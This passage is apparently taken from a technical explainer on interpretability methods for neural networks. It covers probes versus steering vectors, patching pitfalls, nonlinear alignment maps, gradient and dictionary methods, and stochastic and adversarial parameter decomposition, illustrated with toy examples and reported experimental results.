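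### The best probe is not the best steering vector

An intervention can also change a variable that the researcher didn't mean to touch. Suppose the activations store two independent variables, each with variance 1:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The linear probe that best predicts z₁ from the activations is

w₁ = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, z₁) = (1, −0.75)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. This probe reads z₁ exactly, because w₁ · d₁ = 1 and w₁ · d₂ = 0. The corresponding probe for z₂ is w₂ = (0, 1.25).

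To raise z₁ by c without changing z₂, however, we have to add cd₁. With more variables, we can put their directions in the columns of a matrix D. As long as none of the directions is a combination of the others, we have

probe vectors = columns of D(DᵀD)⁻¹

selective steering vectors = columns of D

For each variable, the two vectors point the same way if its direction is at right angles to all the others.

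Now suppose the model uses z₂ and ignores z₁. Adding the probe vector w₁ changes z₂ by w₂ · w₁ = −0.94, so the output changes. Ablating the probe's direction adds 0.6z₁ to z₂, which also changes the output. Both experiments make z₁ look used. Adding d₁ has no effect, which is the right result.

Researchers usually don't know d₁, but they can often estimate it from averages. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for the sentences about Mary and John. For each name in each role, they took the average activation over sentences with that name in that role and subtracted the average over all sentences. They did the same for the order of the names. These estimates let them edit each property separately.

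This method depends on the properties varying independently. If z₁ and z₂ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the average activation when z₁ = 1 is d₁ + 0.9d₂. Adding this vector raises z₂ almost as much as z₁, so a researcher might credit z₁ with an effect that comes entirely from z₂.

### Pulling two properties apart

A patch can also succeed because its direction tracks a proxy. Suppose researchers find a direction using "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets", and patching along it switches the model's next word between "is" and "are". The direction might track whether the subject is plural, or whether the most recent noun is. To find out, they need sentences in which the two nouns differ:

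| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singular last noun | The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet |
| Plural last noun | The key to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinets |

Let s be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and define n the same way for the last noun. Suppose the average value along the direction is a·s + b·n. We can find only a + b from the original sentences. If the value is 2 for "The keys to the cabinets" and 1 for "The keys to the cabinet", then a + b = 2 and a − b = 1, so a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The value therefore depends mostly on whether the subject is plural, but also on whether the last noun is.

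The next step is to patch into "The key to the cabinet" from each of the mixed sentences. "The keys to the cabinet" changes only the subject's number, and "The key to the cabinets" changes only the last noun's number. If the direction carries the subject's number to later layers, the first patch should move the model towards "are" and the second should have little effect. If it carries the proxy, the reverse should happen.

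The researchers should also record the model's answers to the mixed sentences without patching. If the model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it can't be relying on the last noun alone. The direction might still track the last noun, in which case the model must get the subject's number from somewhere else.

*Parasite Features* (2026) tests a claim that should be false, that a direction for the gender of a sentence's subject controls the number of its verb. Changing "he" to "she" shouldn't change "is" to "are". But suppose an inert neuron responds to gender. A patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's direction for number could turn a difference in gender into a change in number, just as the patch in the small network turned the unread coordinate into an output.

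### Maps that can fit a random network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually looks for linear directions, but its general form also allows nonlinear maps. Researchers first propose an algorithm that the model might be using, then train an invertible map φ from the activations to new coordinates and assign some of these coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. To test this assignment, they replace one variable's coordinates with their values from another input, convert back to activations with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the model. The interchange intervention accuracy is how often the model's output matches the algorithm's output when the same variable is replaced there.

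Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, almost any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- different inputs always produce different activations
- at every layer, some activation can produce each possible output
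- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps

Under these assumptions, the activations identify the input, so φ can compute any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer, so the map can carry out the whole algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on untrained networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, with the inputs equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a flexible map, a random network matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time. In a trained network, flexible maps matched almost perfectly in every layer, while the match with linear maps became much worse in the third layer. The linear result alone might suggest that the variables were no longer there.

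On the task with two names, flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. Linear maps followed the model's ability more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that the maps were solving part of it themselves.

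The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but they failed on names that were not in the training data. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so a map learned from limited data may have memorised which names need which changes.

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this, since it reports no known variable that a pretrained language model both stores nonlinearly and uses. But the direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear and still produced a misleading patch, so using only linear maps isn't enough by itself.

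### Checks for each kind of error

Researchers can check for a dormant route by patching the whole component at the same place and comparing the effects. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the single direction had a large effect and patching the whole component had none. The check doesn't catch every case, because patching all three coordinates of the small network gives the same output as patching the misleading direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole state, which raises some doubt about that direction too.

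Researchers can also check whether the patch produces combinations of values that never occur on real inputs. The size of the change doesn't reliably reveal this, since a patch along one direction never changes the activation more than patching all of it would. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reduces the risk by choosing subspaces whose values depend little on one another, so that mixing values from different inputs is more likely to give a realistic activation. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, where signals from earlier components to that position can't bypass the patch.

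When variables overlap, the main check is to measure what else the intervention changes. Researchers should steer with an estimate of d₁ instead of a probe vector, then use probes to see whether other variables also change. They should also try random vectors of the same length, as in ablation experiments. If the properties are correlated in the data, researchers need inputs that separate them, like the mixed sentences about keys, to estimate the direction and to test it.

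To check a flexible map, researchers can train the same kind of map on a random network and on a false claim, such as that gender controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and count only the improvement over those results. They should also test the map on names and wording it hasn't seen. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the flexible maps failed on new names. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect on new names and sentences, so a patch that generalises can still use a dormant route.

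## Which methods search for features through the model's computation?

Interventions test directions that researchers have already found, while other methods use the model's later computation to search for them. The simplest use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Others train a dictionary to reproduce the output of a layer or the whole model, and the most thorough decompose the weights.

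### Gradients

For the network that outputs x₁ − x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is g = (1, −1) on every input. The average of (u · g)² measures how strongly the output responds to a direction u:

along (1, 1)/√2: 0

along (1, −1)/√2: 2

PCA on the activations puts the unused direction first because that direction has 95% of the variance. PCA on the gradients, without subtracting their average, finds the used direction and gives the unused one no weight. This also works for the network that approximates x², where the gradient is always (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.2), the direction that the next layer reads.

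Gradients show which part of the space a model uses, but summing their squared components along a direction doesn't show how the model divides that part. Model C, from the discussion of activations alone, outputs x and y, while model D outputs (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. In both models, the sum of (u · g)² over the two outputs, where g is each output's gradient, is 1 for every unit vector u, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

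Gradients measure the effects of small changes, which can also be a poor guide to the effects of large ones. If a model answers "yes" whenever some sum exceeds 0.5, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, although the answer depends entirely on the sum. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar problem in transformers. Once an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes hardly affect it, so gradients understate the effect of removing its input.

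A gradient can point partly along a direction in which the activations never vary. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the activations are (x, 0, x) and the gradient is (0, 2, 1), although the second coordinate is always 0. Multiplying each coordinate's gradient by its value gives a product called an attribution, here (0, 0, x), which correctly credits the output to the third coordinate.

An attribution-based dictionary penalises latents for their attributions instead of their values. One possible objective is

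‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁ d₁ · g| + |z₂ d₂ · g| + …)

with the penalty added up over the model's outputs. Latents that the model doesn't read add nothing to the penalty. Unlike an ordinary sparsity penalty, this one can distinguish models C and D:

| Model and input | Penalty with latents for x and y | Penalty with latents for sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| C, x = 1 and y = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C, x = 1 and y = 1 | 2 | 2 |
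| D, x = 1 and y = 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| D, x = 1 and y = 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Over a mixture of these inputs, the penalty favours x and y for model C, and the sum and difference for model D. Both choices match what the model uses. This calculation is encouraging, but objectives built on attributions tend to be brittle in training, and because they rely on gradients, they don't capture the effects of large changes.

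### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe a method that avoids gradients as a measure of importance. (This is Dan Braun, not the Braun of the elephant demonstrations.) An end-to-end sparse autoencoder, which Braun and others had introduced in 2024, replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, runs the rest of the model, and compares the outputs. If f stands for the rest of the model and D measures the difference between two outputs, the objective is roughly

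D(f(h), f(ĥ)) + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Reconstructing variation that doesn't affect the output no longer improves the dictionary's score. For the network that outputs x₁ − x₂, the dictionary can leave out the direction with 95% of the variance.

When x and y are rarely active together, the sparsity penalty still favours latents for x and y in both model C and model D, and those latents reproduce both models' outputs exactly. Training on the output removes directions the model doesn't use, but it can still divide the used directions incorrectly.

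A dictionary might also produce the right output through the wrong computation, as the patch in Makelov and colleagues' network did. To make this less likely, some versions also compare the activations in later layers with their original values, but this requires the dictionary to preserve any variation in those layers that the model doesn't use.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and the rotated curve

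A transcoder imitates one layer. It takes the layer's input r and predicts its output from a few latents, each with a direction eᵢ that it reads and a direction dᵢ that it writes:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · r + bᵢ)

minimise ‖layer(r) − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

If the layer is an MLP, the transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct the MLP's neuron activations, so the nine leftover directions in the x² example don't appear. The transcoder would still need several latents to approximate x², but they would all write to the same output.

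A crosscoder takes activations from several layers and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents, so each latent has a separate direction dᵢ in every layer. Its objective sums the reconstruction errors across the layers and penalises active latents. Sharing latents across layers helps researchers recognise the same variable when it appears in more than one layer.

Both methods use more of the model than an ordinary SAE does, but the features they find can still reflect structure that comes from the data. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie on a circle of radius 1, and the layer only rotates the plane, mapping each input r to Rr for some rotation R. The layer applies the same rotation to every point in the plane, so its computation doesn't depend on the inputs lying on a circle.

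A transcoder that can use only one latent per input can divide the circle into N equal stretches, one for each of its N latents. Each latent reads along pᵢ, the midpoint of its stretch, and writes along the rotated point Rpᵢ. The largest error is sin(π/N), which is 0.31 for 10 latents and 0.03 for 100. The objective keeps improving as the dictionary grows, and with 100 latents the layer appears to have 100 specialised operations. Four latents would reproduce the rotation exactly everywhere in the plane, but that solution is less sparse because up to two latents are active at a time.

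A crosscoder trained on both sides of the layer would find the same stretches. Each latent's direction would be pᵢ before the rotation and Rpᵢ after it. Training on both sides doesn't help, because the circle is present in both.

A transcoder is a new network, usually wider than the layer it imitates. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it can carry out computations that the original layer could not represent. If it matches the layer's outputs on the training text, the training objective does not penalise it for computing them differently.

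### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. It writes them as a sum of parameter components and looks for the components that the model needs on each input. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in January 2025, with three requirements:

- the components add up to the original weights
- as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input
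- each is as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer

For example, suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across different layers. One component could contain all the weights involved. Removing it should change the output on texts where the model uses the fact, but not on other texts.

Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component. An arbitrary category such as "cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network has a component for that category. This is close to the definition of a feature of the model.

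The requirement about the sum rules out the 100 operations in the rotated-circle example. Give each point pᵢ its own component, Rpᵢpᵢᵀ, which reads along pᵢ and writes Rpᵢ. Any one of them gives the right output at its own point. But 100 evenly spaced points satisfy

p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + … + p₁₀₀p₁₀₀ᵀ = 50I

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The components therefore add up to 50R instead of R. Dividing each by 50 corrects the sum, but then one component produces only 2% of the output. The better solution is a single component, R. Braun and colleagues make the same argument for linear layers of any dimension.

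To find the components, they estimated how much each one contributed to the output, kept the k components with the largest attributions, and trained those to reproduce the output without the others. They tested this on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network had 50 neurons and computed 100 simple functions, much like the larger layer that Chughtai and Bushnaq imagined. The method found a component for each function. It also did so when the neurons were split between two layers, though more of the components then mixed two functions.

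The method was impractical for anything larger. Every component was as large as the whole model, the results depended heavily on the choice of k, and the attributions had the usual weaknesses of gradients.

### Removing parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix W into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ:

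W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix. Given an activation h, it outputs (v · h)u, which always lies along u and depends only on the component of h along v. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into full components.

In the network that outputs x₁ − x₂, the output weights are already a single subcomponent that reads along (1, −1). No subcomponent corresponds to the unused direction because the weights don't read it.

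Instead of attributions, the method uses causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. At g = 1, the model needs the whole subcomponent. At g = 0, researchers should be able to remove any amount of it without changing the output. They multiply each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every choice of all the r's, so unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination and to any degree.

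Testing the removal of every combination of supposedly unimportant components is necessary because a false decomposition can still meet the requirement about the sum. For example, it could keep the 100 circle components at full strength and add one more, −49R, which brings the total to R. On the input pᵢ, it could count only component i as important, and removing all the others together would leave the correct output. But removing only −49R would leave 50R, making the output 50 times too large.

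Because there are infinitely many combinations, the method draws the r's at random during training and penalises any change in the output. Small neural networks learn to predict each subcomponent's importance, and another penalty keeps the predictions low so that the method doesn't simply treat every subcomponent as important. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the small networks from the earlier work, and in two harder ones where the attribution-based version had not worked well.

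### Why adversarial removal is stricter

Random removal can miss rare combinations of subcomponents whose removal changes the output a lot. For example, 10,000 unimportant subcomponents might cancel out because half of them raise some output by 0.001 each and the other half lower it by 0.001 each. If researchers multiply each subcomponent by a random number between 0 and 1, the effects still mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.03. But removing all the subcomponents that lower the output raises it by 5.

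The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, searches for such combinations. At each training step, it adjusts the r's to change the output as much as possible, then adjusts the subcomponents and importance predictions to reduce that change. It also uses random removal and penalizes subcomponents that are important too often. Without this penalty, one subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

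Explanations of different inputs can be combined if they pass the stricter test. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should still explain its outputs on both. The lookup table for the circle fails this test because each added component distorts the others' outputs.

But a strict enough adversary can also reject a reasonable description. In the example with 10,000 subcomponents, the tiny effects might be accidental overlaps that never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how resistant a decomposition should be to adversarial removal. They suggest judging it by the removals someone might actually want to make.

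### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on the Pile. They split its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were noticeably important at least once, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

They measured the model's loss on new text while keeping different sets of subcomponents, and compared each result with the model's own training history.

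| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the live subcomponents predict text as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. The loss increases by only 0.23, but the last improvements in a model's loss take most of its training.

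The subcomponents are robust to mild adversarial removal but not to a stronger adversary. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination to remove, the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the originals, was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal.

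Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could explain a single prediction. After "< u, v", the model gives a closing bracket, ">", a probability of 0.547. They found a set of only 14 subcomponents that made the same prediction with everything else removed. The set failed completely when adversarial amounts of the other subcomponents were left in, so it was misleading as a full account of the prediction. It still included important steps, since removing two of the 14 from the original model lowered the probability to 0.046.

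The decomposition also revealed computations spread across several attention heads. One pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens in many heads of the same layer. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. A researcher who patched one head at a time could easily underestimate the pair's effect.

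### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues found that their parameter decomposition balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP, or active parameters. But the comparison favoured their method, because they scored the methods on the model's output and had trained only the parameter decomposition on it. When they matched the objectives, it no longer had a clear lead. However, the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they had trained on, while the parameter decomposition did well on several.

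In another test, a language model had to pick the odd one out from several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents. Transcoders trained end to end scored worse, so training on the output can make latents harder to understand.

The clearest advantage of the decompositions over transcoders was less feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to divide broad latents into narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In each case, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. For transcoders, the number of active latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The rotated-circle example gives reason to expect this, because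 a transcoder gains by cutting the data into smaller pieces, while extra subcomponents would interfere with one another.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, changing the direction it writes should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the model's score for "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

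The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both kinds of text. The researchers also say they chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else.

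The edit is good evidence that the subcomponent's reading direction detects emoticons. It is weaker evidence about what the subcomponent did before the edit, since connecting any reliable emoticon detector to "o" might have had a similar result.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran a more demanding test on a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found subcomponents specific to each phrase, then rescaled and swapped the directions those subcomponents write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions hardly changed. The edit used only directions that the subcomponents already read and wrote, so it tests both halves of the explanation. They tried it on two pairs of subcomponents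 and on a memorised phrase, which is an easy case.

### Decomposing only what matters for some texts

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method saves computation by looking only for the subcomponents that process chosen inputs. One large leftover component holds the rest of the weights. During training, the method removes adversarially selected amounts of this leftover on the chosen inputs but leaves it in place on ordinary text.

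The experiment used the same four-layer model as Bushnaq and colleagues and focused on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on every other language tested.

The decomposition needed the ordinary text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the 12-layer model using only the numpy and pandas phrases, the subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text. The activations for two phrases occupy a small part of the space, and they don't constrain the subcomponents' directions outside it. So even a method that works on weights can pick up accidents of the data if the sample is insufficient.

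### Tying weights to activation features

In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* proposed a method that scales to much larger models by bringing activations back into the search. For a weight matrix with input x and output y = Wx, it learns subcomponents that satisfy

y ≈ g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each g is 0 or 1. The g values that switch the subcomponents on and off must also reconstruct the residual stream, as an SAE's latents do. This pairs each subcomponent with a feature of the activations that it reads or writes.

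The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case in which v is the transcoder's reading direction, u is its writing direction, g is 1 whenever the latent is active, and there is no requirement to rebuild the residual stream. The paper compares its method with this version of a transcoder and with the adversarial decomposition, using one weight matrix from each of three models. The table gives the methods' scores for picking the odd text out, where guessing would score 0.20.

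| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to activations | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The paper also removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE latent and measured how far the change was confined to that latent. On Qwen-3-8B, the new method did 6.7 times as well as removing random subcomponents, while the adversarial decomposition did 0.9 times as well. The paper attributes the difference to the training signal, which has to pass back through all the later layers in the adversarial version. The new method checks the output of each matrix directly. Adding this check to the adversarial version improved its scores only slightly.

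These results are a serious problem for applying the current adversarial version to large models. They are weaker evidence that the new method finds the features a model uses. The tests give higher scores to subcomponents that are easy to describe and line up with SAE latents, and the new method trains its subcomponents to match features of the activations.

The method also drops the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination. Many scores fell when the paper added versions of these requirements to its transcoder, but those scores don't measure how well the requirements rule out false decompositions, which is their purpose. Without them, the rotated circle is a problem again. The method could split a matrix that only rotates the plane into 100 subcomponents, each with its own stretch of the circle, and they would rebuild both the matrix's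 output and the residual stream. The method must also reproduce everything the matrix writes, whether or not any later layer uses it.

Still, it can provide good candidates for testing. Applied to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, it found subcomponents for several known steps in the task with Mary and John. Removing one pair of subcomponents from an attention head in layer 8 strongly reduced the head's usual attention pattern.

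### What the decompositions leave uncertain

So far, adversarial removal has given clear results only in small models, the largest with about 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. On the matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, the subcomponents it found scored close to chance. The targeted version reduces the computation needed to answer narrow questions, but fully decomposing a leading language model would require far more computation than anyone has yet used to decompose one.

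The importances also depend on the text, although the weights don't. If every example in a sample had x₁ = x₂, the network that outputs x₁ − x₂ would always return 0, and its only output subcomponent would look unimportant even though it matters whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. In a language model, a trained network predicts the importances, so they can be wrong even on texts that resemble its training data.

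Redundant mechanisms cause a different error. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the right answer, a decomposition can label one important and the other unimportant, because every combination that keeps the first still produces that answer. The penalty on importance encourages this, so the description leaves out the second mechanism even though it is active in the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey made a preliminary study of the problem and consider it unsolved.

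It is also doubtful that a large network has one true set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the idea needs a philosophical commitment beyond toy models. Their full decompositions from different random seeds agreed only partly. The average similarity between the best-matching subcomponents was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for those they read, where 1 means identical. Vigouroux and Sharkey found stronger agreement for the two Python phrases, especially in the directions that subcomponents read.

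Some of the disagreement may come from splitting mechanisms into rank-one parts. If a layer copies a plane unchanged, its matrix is aaᵀ + bbᵀ for any two perpendicular directions a and b in that plane. Two runs could end up with directions 45 degrees apart and get best matches of only 0.71, even though they found the same mechanism. Comparing whole groups of subcomponents would avoid this, but Bushnaq and colleagues haven't carefully tuned their grouping method, and it can't yet join subcomponents that act at different positions in the text.
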